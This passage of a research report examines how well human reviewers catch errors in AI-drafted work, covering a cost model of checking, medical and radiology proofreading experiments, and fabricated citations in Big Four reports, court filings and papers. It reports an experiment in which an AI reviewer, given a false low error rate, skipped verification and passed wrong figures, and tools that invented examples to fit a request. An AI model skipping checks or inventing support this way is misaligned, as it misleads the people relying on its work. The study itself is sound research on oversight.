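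People can also skip a check because they believe somebody else has done it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, and only 3.2% said reviewers do. If an author relies on peer review and the reviewer relies on the author, both can leave the same reference unopened. The junior consultant and the manager in the Marenian case can rely on each other in the same way, and the partner may then sign the briefing because both have approved it, though perhaps none of the three has opened the central bank's notice. New York's model rule makes the person who signs responsible, but it leaves the firm to decide who reads the sources.

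Xu and colleagues' survey and Ouyang and Narechania's observations describe these causes but don't measure how much each contributes. This matters because the causes need different remedies. More time won't help a manager who thinks that the junior has already checked everything, and someone with half an hour to check forty sources will run short even if the task is clearly theirs.

### How much checking is worth the time

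Some of this behaviour could be rational. If errors are rare enough and do little enough harm, a reviewer should spend the time on something else. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when this is the case, using a mathematical model based on wartime research into searching for hidden targets. Lijo is an independent researcher who also builds AI software.

The model concerns a draft that contains one error with probability q and otherwise none. If there is an error, a reviewer who spends V minutes looking for it finds it with probability:

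1 − e^(−V/k)

Here k is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. If k is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, because the longer a reviewer has looked without finding an error, the less likely it is that there is one.

Repairing an error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, often for someone else. Catching one therefore saves c − R minutes. At the start of the review, one minute of looking has a chance of about q/k of finding an error, so its expected benefit is q(c − R)/k minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if that is more than the one minute it costs, which means that q must be above:

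k/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes if it escapes. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the chance of an error is higher than that, the reviewer should keep checking until another minute would save less than a minute of later work on average. The best checking time is k × ln(q/threshold). For a draft with a 10% chance of an error, that is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

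The table applies the same formula to other error rates.

| Chance that the draft has an error | Best checking time | Chance that an error escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

The last column shows that once a draft is risky enough to check, a reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and makes the best use of time leaves the same share of errors in the finished document, however good the tool is. If the tool improves from a 10% error rate to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes, but the client's document is no more accurate. To reduce escaped errors in this range, a company has to make checking faster, for instance by having the assistant quote the passage that supports each claim, or get reviewers to give more weight to the consequences of an escaped error.

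Trusting the tool too much is expensive. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer spends less than a minute on the draft instead of 12, and the chance that an error escapes rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The review itself is about 12 minutes shorter. But the extra errors cost an average of about 46 minutes later, so the firm loses about 33.5 minutes per draft. For a reviewer who overestimates the tool's reliability by a factor of m, Lijo's general formula for the loss is:

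k(m − 1 − ln m)

This holds as long as the reviewer still does some checking. Underestimating the tool by the same factor of ten wastes only about seven minutes, so a reviewer unsure of the error rate should assume it is high.

A manager who measures only how quickly reports get finished will see the over-trusting reviewer as more productive. That reviewer may even be acting sensibly in their own interest. A reviewer who expects to bear only 50 of the 600 minutes has a threshold of 5/40, or 12.5%, and so has no reason to check a draft with a 10% error rate. Reviewers may therefore check little because they trust the drafts too much or because they have little personally at stake, and Lijo acknowledges that the two can't be distinguished using published data on consultants.

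Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check a tool's output less as they gain experience with it, but by the model's estimate, justifying this would take a lot of experience. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The opinion doesn't strictly require this much, because it lets lawyers reduce checking but not skip it. Still, a lawyer who has tried a tool on a dozen matters without a problem knows very little about whether its error rate is a few percent.

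### Where the model fits cited reports badly

Lijo's model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters. A report with 40 citations, one in five of them unsupported, has about eight. Fixing the wrong deadline leaves the other seven, which the model does not account for.

One way round this is to treat each citation as a separate small draft with a 20% error rate. With Lijo's other numbers unchanged, the best checking time is about 16 minutes per citation, or ten and a half hours for the report. Few firms would pay for that, and most unsupported citations probably don't take ten hours to fix. If each takes an hour instead, the threshold rises to 10%, and the best checking time falls to about three and a half minutes per citation, or two hours and twenty minutes in total. Reviewers then miss about four of the eight errors. The best checking time depends heavily on how long a missed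 error takes to fix, which Lijo didn't measure and most firms have probably never estimated.

A single value of k doesn't suit the different kinds of error either, since a reviewer can find a dead link in seconds but may never notice an omission. Spending 12 minutes clicking on links is a different review from spending 12 minutes reading two sources, but the model treats them alike. The model also leaves out false alarms, when a reviewer spends time on a sentence that turns out to be correct.

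The model is more useful for showing why people check too little than for setting a time budget. Its result on over-trust is more robust than its exact numbers, because Lijo proves that a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower will never check more or let fewer errors through, however detection depends on time spent checking.

### Lijo's experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions using AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted briefs giving three financial figures for each of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong quarter or another company's result. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reviewed the drafts. It could look up the correct figures one at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes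 and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 4.5%.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked nothing up in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. The model of checking correctly predicts an increase, but it predicts a gradual one.

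Lijo then told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up. A wrong figure reached the final brief 22.5% of the time, but never did when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

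In every review that missed an error, the reviewer never looked up a line that would have shown the figure was wrong. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. The errors were missed entirely through lack of effort, at least on a task where comparing two numbers is enough to find the mistake. Comparing a sentence with a long regulation takes more judgement, so opening the right page may not be enough.

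The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Lijo tested one model whose instructions listed its costs, and a person reviewing a client report has no such list. A person may also get tired or feel awkward about questioning a colleague's work. Experiments with human reviewers have measured catch rates directly, and in one of them, consultants using AI worked faster but made more mistakes on a task the AI handled badly.

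### If a reviewer opens one link in eight

Suppose that the Marenian briefing has 40 links and three of them are bad. The reviewer opens each link with a probability of 12%, the click rate for ChatGPT in Ouyang and Narechania's study, and chooses without regard to which ones are bad. The chance of opening at least one of the three is:

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 32%

About two times in three, the reviewer opens none of the three bad links and so has no reason to worry about the links left unopened. The chance of opening all three is about 0.2%. If one citation in five were unsupported, eight links would be bad, and the chance of opening at least one would rise to 64%.

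These figures are illustrative, because 12 students judging chatbot answers are a weak guide to how consultants read reports. A good reviewer would also open the sources for the deadline and the cost estimate before the source for Marenia's population, rather than choosing at random. But if all three bad links are unsupported citations and the reviewer notices the mismatch on only half the pages they open, the chance of finding at least one falls from 32% to 17%.

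The reviewer's next step matters more than the single error found. A reviewer who corrects the deadline and moves on has probably left two bad links in the briefing, but one who treats the error as a warning and opens the other links may find both. A second reviewer can also help if the two choose which links to open independently. If each opens 12% of the links, the chance that at least one of them opens a bad link is about 54%. The second review adds almost nothing if both open only the first five links.

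## How many errors reviewers catch in experiments

A reviewer who opens the central bank's notice still has to see that it gives firms six months, not twelve. To measure how often people catch such mistakes, researchers plant known errors in a text and count how many a reviewer finds. Much of this evidence comes from medicine, where many doctors already review AI drafts. None of the experiments below used a business report with citations, so some of their results apply to the Marenian briefing better than others.

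### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Primary care physicians increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients because messages and paperwork have piled up, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. The physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, much as a manager would with a junior's report.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patient messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors properly. Based on these figures,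 about 20 physicians probably took part, and five to seven of them (25% to 35%) probably caught each error.

That rate is low for professionals reading about their own subject. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few participants, but one unusually difficult error can't explain the low rate, since about 13 physicians missed even the error that was caught most often.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which is surprising because an omission leaves no text to question. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to find. The physicians' training could explain their result. A doctor who reads a reply about chest pain expects advice on when to seek urgent help and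 may notice if it is missing, whereas a consultant has no such expectations about the exemptions in a Marenian regulation.

*For the record* also reports that human review did much better on speech recognition notes, reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of almost 90%. But speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's errors read smoothly, so the lower catch rate is probably the better guide to AI reports.

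### Clinicians with the source in front of them

Reviewers do better with the source in front of them, but still miss many errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians do 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. In the 38 reviews done without software to help them, the clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted anything important that the summary had left out, and then edited the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions.

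A language model made these errors while summarising; nobody planted them. Another model, GPT-5, then identified them by comparing each summary with its source and with a human-written summary. The three clinicians' catch rates varied widely (70%, 63% and 20%), although all three had co-authored the paper and had good reason to be careful.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement about what is important. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these matched an omission on GPT-5's list. When two clinicians labelled a separate sample, they agreed with each other only slightly more than with GPT-5. Some of the missed omissions may therefore be sentences that a clinician read and judged unimportant. A reviewer who doesn't know how many customers the client expects could likewise dismiss the Marenian exemption for firms with fewer than 5,000 customers as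 a minor detail.

The clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source didn't support. This figure may overstate how many errors they noticed, because one of them rewrote most summaries from scratch.

The unaided reviews took 11.4 minutes on average, or 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text. At that pace, reviewing 40 sources of 100 sentences each would take more than nine hours, and a reviewer with the clinicians' average catch rate would still miss half of the omissions.

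### Experience and the kind of error

Radiologists write a report on each scan, and a colleague often checks it, so researchers have studied their proofreading. For *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 reports, added 50 correct reports, and gave all 100 to 12 radiologists. The group included four seniors, four attendings (qualified specialists with less experience) and four residents, who are still in training. The table combines the results of the four readers at each level.

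| Kind of error | Seniors | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right confused | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Wrong word inserted | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling mistake | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Omission | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong date, unit, numbering or similar | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All errors | 81% | 68% | 45% |

Individual catch rates ranged from 36% for one resident to 94% for one senior. For omissions alone, the range was 42% to 92%. Each kind of error appeared only 8 to 18 times, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the seniors did best and the residents worst in every row. The wrong deadline in the Marenian briefing most resembles a wrong date or unit, and residents caught fewer than a quarter of the errors of that kind.

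The radiologists rarely raised false alarms. At least 84% of the errors that each of them reported were real.

Most of these errors were also easier to find than those in a research report, because the evidence was on the same page. One scan report described fluid in the patient's sinuses but left it out of the conclusion, which called the scan normal. A careful reader can spot that contradiction without opening another document, whereas the Marenian briefing has no internal contradictions.

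Other radiology studies have found both higher and lower rates. In an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the planted errors, while attendings and residents caught 80.0%, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Shen and colleagues mention another study, on reports of head scans, in which readers caught 33% to 69% of factual errors. Reading time doesn't obviously explain the difference. Gertz's fastest reader spent 25 seconds on each report and Shen's fastest spent 109, yet Gertz's readers caught more errors on average. The reports and errors differed, so this doesn't show that working faster is harmless.

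The number of errors in a text may also affect the catch rate. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted in each. They recorded an average of 1.3 errors per reading when there were one or two, 2.7 when there were three or four, and 4.2 when there were five to seven. Using the middle of each range, that is about 87%, 77% and 70% of the errors. Some of the errors they recorded may not have been the planted ones, although they recorded only three in 32 readings of reports without any. Perhaps people relax once they have found a few errors. If so, reviewers would catch a particularly low share of the errors in a client report with eight bad citations.

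### Warnings, searches and confidence

Someone who knows little about a subject has to judge an answer partly by how it reads. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 419 people in the United States, using answers to general questions such as what colour the sun is when viewed from space. Each person read 18 answers, of which six were correct, six contained a subtle error (the sun looks pale violet), and six contained a glaring one (it is neon green, and space agencies keep this secret). GPT-3.5, a much older model, wrote the answers, but the experiment tested the readers.

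The participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. A reader who rates a false answer above 3 probably hasn't caught the error, though the ratings don't directly measure how many errors were caught. About half of the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Subtle errors had an average rating of 3.29 without the warning and 3.13 with it, both above the midpoint of the scale. Glaring errors averaged 2.56 without it and 2.30 with it. The warning thus made people a little more suspicious of false answers and hardly changed their ratings of correct ones.

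Search results have a larger effect. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a later experiment with 560 people. One group saw only the answers, a second saw the same answers with three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves. The first group rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than subtly wrong ones. The gap was 0.62 points for the group given results and 0.74 for the group that searched. Searching also raised people's ratings of correct answers, but being given results didn't.

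About 91% of the searches returned the right answer, yet people gave subtle errors an average rating of about 3.4. A reviewer can make a similar mistake with an unsupported citation by opening the page, seeing that it concerns the right regulation, and not noticing that the number of months is different.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they would notice errors. Those who said they enjoyed analytical thinking were more confident in all their ratings, but they were better than others only at judging glaring errors. A manager who picks the most confident colleague to review a report may gain very little.

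Looking things up can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. People tend to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

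The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the search experiment used general questions whose answers were usually on the first page of results. For a month-old regulation in a small country, the first page may contain an article about the neighbouring country's twelve-month deadline, and a reviewer who expects twelve months may mistake it for confirmation.

In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-4, which on its own got 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall, so it probably led some people away from right answers. A reviewer can do the equivalent by searching for evidence against the twelve-month deadline as well as for it. This takes little time, and doubting a correct deadline for a few minutes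 does much less harm than approving a wrong one.

### Consultants on a task that the model handled badly

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants who used GPT-4 to do their own analysis instead of reviewing someone else's. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked 25% faster, according to Lijo. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they knew the model handled badly. Consultants with the model finished this task faster too, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

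The researchers compared only the final answers, so this result isn't a catch rate. But those 19 consultants were able to solve the problem and still didn't correct the model. Someone who can do the work may not notice an error in a finished answer, which is easy to overlook when a firm chooses a reviewer. However, none of the answers in the experiment went to a client, so checking may have seemed less worthwhile than it would at work.

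Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who knows payment regulation well should therefore improve the Marenian briefing a lot, while a generalist may remove some errors and introduce others.

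Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment on how well people judge a model's answers, and found that much of the participants' success probably came from knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. It may last longest on obscure subjects, but only if the firm has someone who knows the subject.

### What carries over to research reports

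People in an experiment know that someone will count the errors they miss, so they probably try harder than they do at work. They also have more errors to find. Shen and colleagues' test set contained 64 errors per 100 reports, whereas an AI model they ran over 800 real reports found 117 errors that senior radiologists confirmed, or about 15 per 100. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so radiologists probably catch a smaller share at work than in the test. Rarity is less of a problem in research reports, because a draft with 40 citations may contain eight that don't support their claims. However, the reviewer may not expect so many.

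The mix of errors can also make a test too easy. Radiologists caught confusions of left and right most often, and these made up 28% of the planted errors but only 5% of those in the real reports. Omissions made up 19% of the planted errors and 48% of the real ones.

Natural errors aren't always harder to find than planted ones. Shen and colleagues gave three other radiologists a set of reports from two hospitals, and half of the reports had failed a quality check. The resident caught 61.7% of the 60 errors and the attending 71.7%, both somewhat better than the averages for planted errors. With one reader at each level, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that tests with planted errors overstate how well reviewers do.

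Researchers and reviewers may also disagree about which errors matter. In *RadMatch*, every planted error was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they recorded to be insignificant. A reviewer might notice such an error but leave it in, and an experiment that counts only corrections would record that as a miss.

These experiments differ from the review of a client report mainly in where the evidence is. Shen's radiologists had the evidence on the page, and Bedi's clinicians had one source, typically 50 to 120 sentences long. A reviewer of a client report has dozens of sources and has to open each one. The rates of 80% to 90% for senior radiologists are therefore far too optimistic for unsupported citations. They are more relevant to contradictions within a report, such as a deadline that differs between the summary and a later chapter.

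None of the experiments tested invented studies, and their catch rates may be too low for this kind of error. The catch rate for invented studies depends mostly on whether the reviewer looks up the references. A reviewer who looks up every one could catch nearly all the invented studies, but might catch hardly any by judging them on appearance.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that a professional who reads an AI draft catches a third of its errors if they open few of its sources, and half if they read them. Both figures are rough, and a firm can get better estimates by testing its own reviewers. If it planted five errors in each of ten internal drafts and the reviewers caught a third of the 50, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a catch rate of one-third from one of two-thirds. The firm would have to make sure no planted errors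 reached a client.

### The chance of catching every error

Even a respectable catch rate leaves something behind in most reports that contain several errors. Suppose the Marenian briefing has three, and the reviewer has a one-third chance of catching each. If catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the others, the chance of catching all three is:

(1/3)³ ≈ 4%

The reviewer has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of catching none of the errors, a 44% chance of catching exactly one, and a 22% chance of catching exactly two. The client therefore receives at least one error in about 96% of cases.

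The table repeats the calculation with catch rates from the experiments.

| Reviewers and errors | Catch rate | All three caught | None caught | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, errors in AI drafts | 33% | 4% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Clinicians, omissions with the source at hand | 50% | 13% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Attendings, errors in radiology reports | 68% | 32% | 3% | 0.9 |
| Seniors, errors in radiology reports | 81% | 53% | 1% | 0.6 |

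To catch all three errors 90% of the time, a reviewer would need to catch 96.5% of errors overall, a higher rate than any of Shen's 12 radiologists achieved. If each report had eight errors, a reviewer who catches a third of errors overall would find all eight in about one of every 6,600 reports.

The calculation treats all reviewers as equally good, but Bedi's three clinicians caught 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. If one of them, chosen at random, reviews the briefing, the chance of catching all three errors is about 20%, and so is the chance of catching none. If all three clinicians had the same average catch rate, those chances would be 13% and 12% respectively. Differences between reviewers therefore make both very good and very bad reviews more common. A manager who sees only the corrections can't easily tell a good review from a bad one, because few corrections could mean a good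 draft or a poor review.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If one reviewer catches a third of the errors, a second one might be expected to catch a third of the rest. Together they would catch:

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 56%

With a second reviewer, the chance of catching all three errors would rise from 4% to 17%. This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error, which is rarely true. Both reviewers will notice the dead link to the finance ministry but may overlook the error in the deadline.

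Suppose that half of the errors are easy, with a 60% chance that any one reviewer catches them, and the other half are hard, with a chance of about 7%. One reviewer still catches a third of all errors on average. Two reviewers who work separately catch 84% of the easy errors and 13% of the hard ones. Together they catch 48% of all errors, instead of the 56% they would catch if every error were equally likely to be caught. The first reviewer finds mostly easy errors, so about 70% of the remaining errors are hard, and the second reviewer catches only 23% of them all.

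In general, if errors differ in difficulty and p is the average catch rate, two reviewers catch:

1 − (1 − p)² − V

V is the variance of the catch rate across errors, which measures how much they differ in difficulty. If all errors are equally hard to catch, V is zero and the simple calculation is right. If every reviewer catches the same third of the errors and nobody catches the rest, V is 2/9 and the second reviewer adds nothing.

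Shen and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of radiologists using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 across the pairs. If two reviewers each caught a third of the errors and had a kappa of 0.02 over those errors, together they would catch 55%, almost as many as if their catches were statistically independent. With a kappa of 0.66, they would catch 41%, so the second reviewer would add only about eight percentage points. Choosing two people who tend to notice different things can therefore matter more than adding a third person.

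In 37 of the reviews in Bedi and colleagues' study, software marked passages that the summary might have left out. Its marks covered 56.7% of the omissions, the clinicians highlighted 60.3%, and together they found 79.0%. If the two had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 83%. The shortfall is small, perhaps because software and people miss different things. But the clinicians could see the software's marks, which may have led them to some of the omissions they highlighted.

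Two reviewers at work are likely to overlap more than that in the errors they miss. They often have the same training, read the draft in the same order and slow down at the same places. The second reviewer may also rely on the first. Even in radiology, where a second reading is an established safeguard, experienced readers miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

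A firm can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewers different jobs. In the Marenian case, one person could check the links and references while the other reads the regulation and the central bank's notice without working from the draft. Suppose the second person concentrates on the hard errors and catches 60% of them but only 7% of the easy ones. Together, the two reviewers would catch about 63% of all errors, compared with 48% if both read the briefing the same way.

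## What has passed review and been published

Between August 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found invented or badly wrong sources in reports from all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Similar errors have turned up in court filings and in thousands of scientific papers. Errors in published work stay unknown until someone looks for them, whereas researchers running an experiment already know which errors the text contains.

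### Reports from the Big Four

Deloitte had two cases in one year, both in work that governments had paid for. Its 237-page report on how Australia enforces its welfare rules, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judge. A researcher noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in late August. In the revised version, dated 26 September, Deloitte removed the quotation and the nonexistent sources and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte also wrote that the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations.

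Deloitte had to repay only part of the report's US$290,000 price, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. Coverage of the refund often mentions the full price.

The second report, a 526-page plan for health workers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, cost nearly $1.6 million. It had been public for six months when the Independent, a local news outlet, found that some of its conclusions about cost-effectiveness relied on invented papers. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, with six co-authors, though she had worked with only three of them. Deloitte Canada told Paoli that AI had not written the report but had "selectively" supported a small number of citations, and that correcting them would not change the findings. The claim about the findings is hard to accept without more detail, because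 a conclusion that depends on a nonexistent paper needs a real paper with the same result.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and fake references, exposed the other three firms. It built an automated search that finds and scans public reports from large consultancies. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* includes an investigation of a 44-page EY Canada report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, credited to two partners and a senior manager. Almost all the links in the report's source list were broken or fake, and more than half of the titles matched no real source. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* gives the count as 16 of 27. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports "more than 70 per cent", but this figure also includes incorrect references to sources.

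A careful reader could have found one of EY's errors without opening a source. The summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and says that 30% to 50% of them go unused. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The page 10 claim is cited to a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same invented title in a blog post from six months earlier, so EY's writers or their AI tool may have copied it rather than made it up.

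EY withdrew the report in May 2026, about six months after releasing it, and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. By then, EY consultants in Canada had used the report to promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. More than 60 Australian newspapers had also carried an article that referred to it.

KPMG published a report on AI agents in customer service in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. News stories reported that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate. According to the KPMG investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, 28 of the other 40 loosely match a real source but have a reworded title, and often a wrong author or date as well. The remaining 12 are too vague to trace.

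GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the passages that cited them, and judged that 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. The accuracy of a citation's details was a poor guide to whether the source supported the text. Only 1 of the 5 accurate citations fully supported its passage, compared with 6 of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinated.

Several of the unsupported passages look like the merging and gap-filling that researchers have found in agents' logs. One attributes a Swedish start-up's software to the Austrian electricity company that invested in it. Another describes AI agents at a Japanese railway and cites a press release from 2019 that never mentions AI. The agents mentioned in a source on the telecoms company KPN are human. GPTZero suspects that someone asked a research tool for examples of "agentic AI" and the tool supplied them whether or not they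 existed. Swiss Federal Railways confirmed one of the errors, calling KPMG's description of its AI agents "not accurate", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*.

The PwC case, which involves four reports by PwC Middle East, became public in late July 2026 (OECD, *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation*, 29 July 2026). The PwC investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four fabricated citations across the reports. Unsupported citations were the larger problem. One report says the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use "Citizen Pulse", a PwC system for analysing public feedback. None of the cited pages mentions it, and three of the four are just government websites. Another report says China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but its source gives 3.58 million.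 The 13 million figure appears to be the number of electric cars sold there.

Onweller and colleagues, who are researchers at PwC, had measured this kind of error in AI reports. PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder. New citations would help only if governments actually use Citizen Pulse.

| Report | Came out | Errors became public | Who found them |
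|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | July 2025 | August 2025 | A researcher |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | The Independent |
| EY Canada | Late 2025 | May 2026 | GPTZero |
| KPMG | October 2025 | June 2026 | GPTZero |
| PwC Middle East (four reports) | 2024 to 2026 | July 2026 | GPTZero |

At least one of the PwC reports had been public for about 21 months, since October 2024. Both governments released Deloitte's reports with the errors still in them, so the clients' own reading didn't keep the errors from being published either.

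### What the cases suggest about review

The EY errors are so numerous that poor eyesight for errors can't explain them. A reviewer who picked three of the 27 sources at random and looked them up would have come across at least one of the 16 nonexistent ones with a probability of:

1 − (11/27 × 10/26 × 9/25) ≈ 94%

Even a reviewer who caught only a third of errors, like the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies, would have missed all 16 about 0.15% of the time if each catch were independent. Most likely, nobody looked up the sources. But someone may have looked them up and reported the problem without having the authority to stop the release.

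A spot check might have worked less well at KPMG. A reviewer who searched for one of its reworded titles would often have found a real page on the same subject and might have looked no further. Checking the PwC reports would have taken more work, because someone would have had to read the cited pages. But it takes little expertise to see that a page about American packaging rules doesn't support a claim about batteries. One of PwC's links even contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, which should have prompted an attentive editor to check the sources.

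The firms have explained very little. EY said it takes accuracy seriously and is committed to responsible AI across the organisation. Neither this nor KPMG's statement about human oversight shows whether anyone opened the sources, so an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer missed the errors or no review took place. The two problems call for different remedies.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these stories and recommends its own software in each of them. It also concedes that the software raises more false alarms than it misses real errors, because it flags any citation it can't verify online. Some of its labels are debatable. It classed one of EY's dead links as hallucinated while noting that the article might have been removed, which a web archive search could have helped to settle. However, a staff member checked the software's results for EY by hand, and the firms' own actions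 support the main findings. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, and PwC agreed to change some citations. GPTZero's estimates of the likelihood that AI wrote each report are weaker evidence, but the findings about the citations don't depend on them.

### Court filings

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, apologised to a judge for a filing that contained multiple AI hallucinations, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The firm's restructuring team had submitted the filing in a high-profile case.

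Invented cases in court filings probably come to light sooner and more often than invented studies in consulting reports, because most client reports have no reader who is trying to find mistakes. Opposing lawyers want to find mistakes in a filing, and they can look up every case it cites. The judge's staff may look them up too.

The AI Hallucination Cases database, maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about filings that contain AI fabrications. It shows what goes wrong and how judges respond, but it includes a filing only after somebody has noticed the error and a court has written about it. If the list grows, lawyers may be filing more fabrications, or judges may have become more suspicious. The database leaves out invented cases that law firms caught before filing, as well as filings that lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

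### Fabricated references in scientific papers

The evidence from science is better, because researchers can check the references in millions of papers that nobody had complained about. The largest such study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journal review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

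The team's software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large academic indexes. It then removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and tried Google Scholar. Some real works still didn't match, because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes. The researchers therefore used the level of failed matches from before language models came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the increase above it. This method can't show that any particular reference is fabricated, but it cancels out most ordinary errors.

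By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology papers, 0.27% in PubMed Central, and 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The share was 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Consulting reports are more like SSRN papers than biology papers. At SSRN's rate, a report with 40 references would average 0.76 fabricated ones.

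If the trend up to August continued until December, authors added 146,932 fabricated references to these four collections in 2025. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, but outside SSRN, the share of papers in which at least half of the references had no match barely rose. Reviewers therefore can't expect fabrications to make up most of a reference list, as they did in EY's report.

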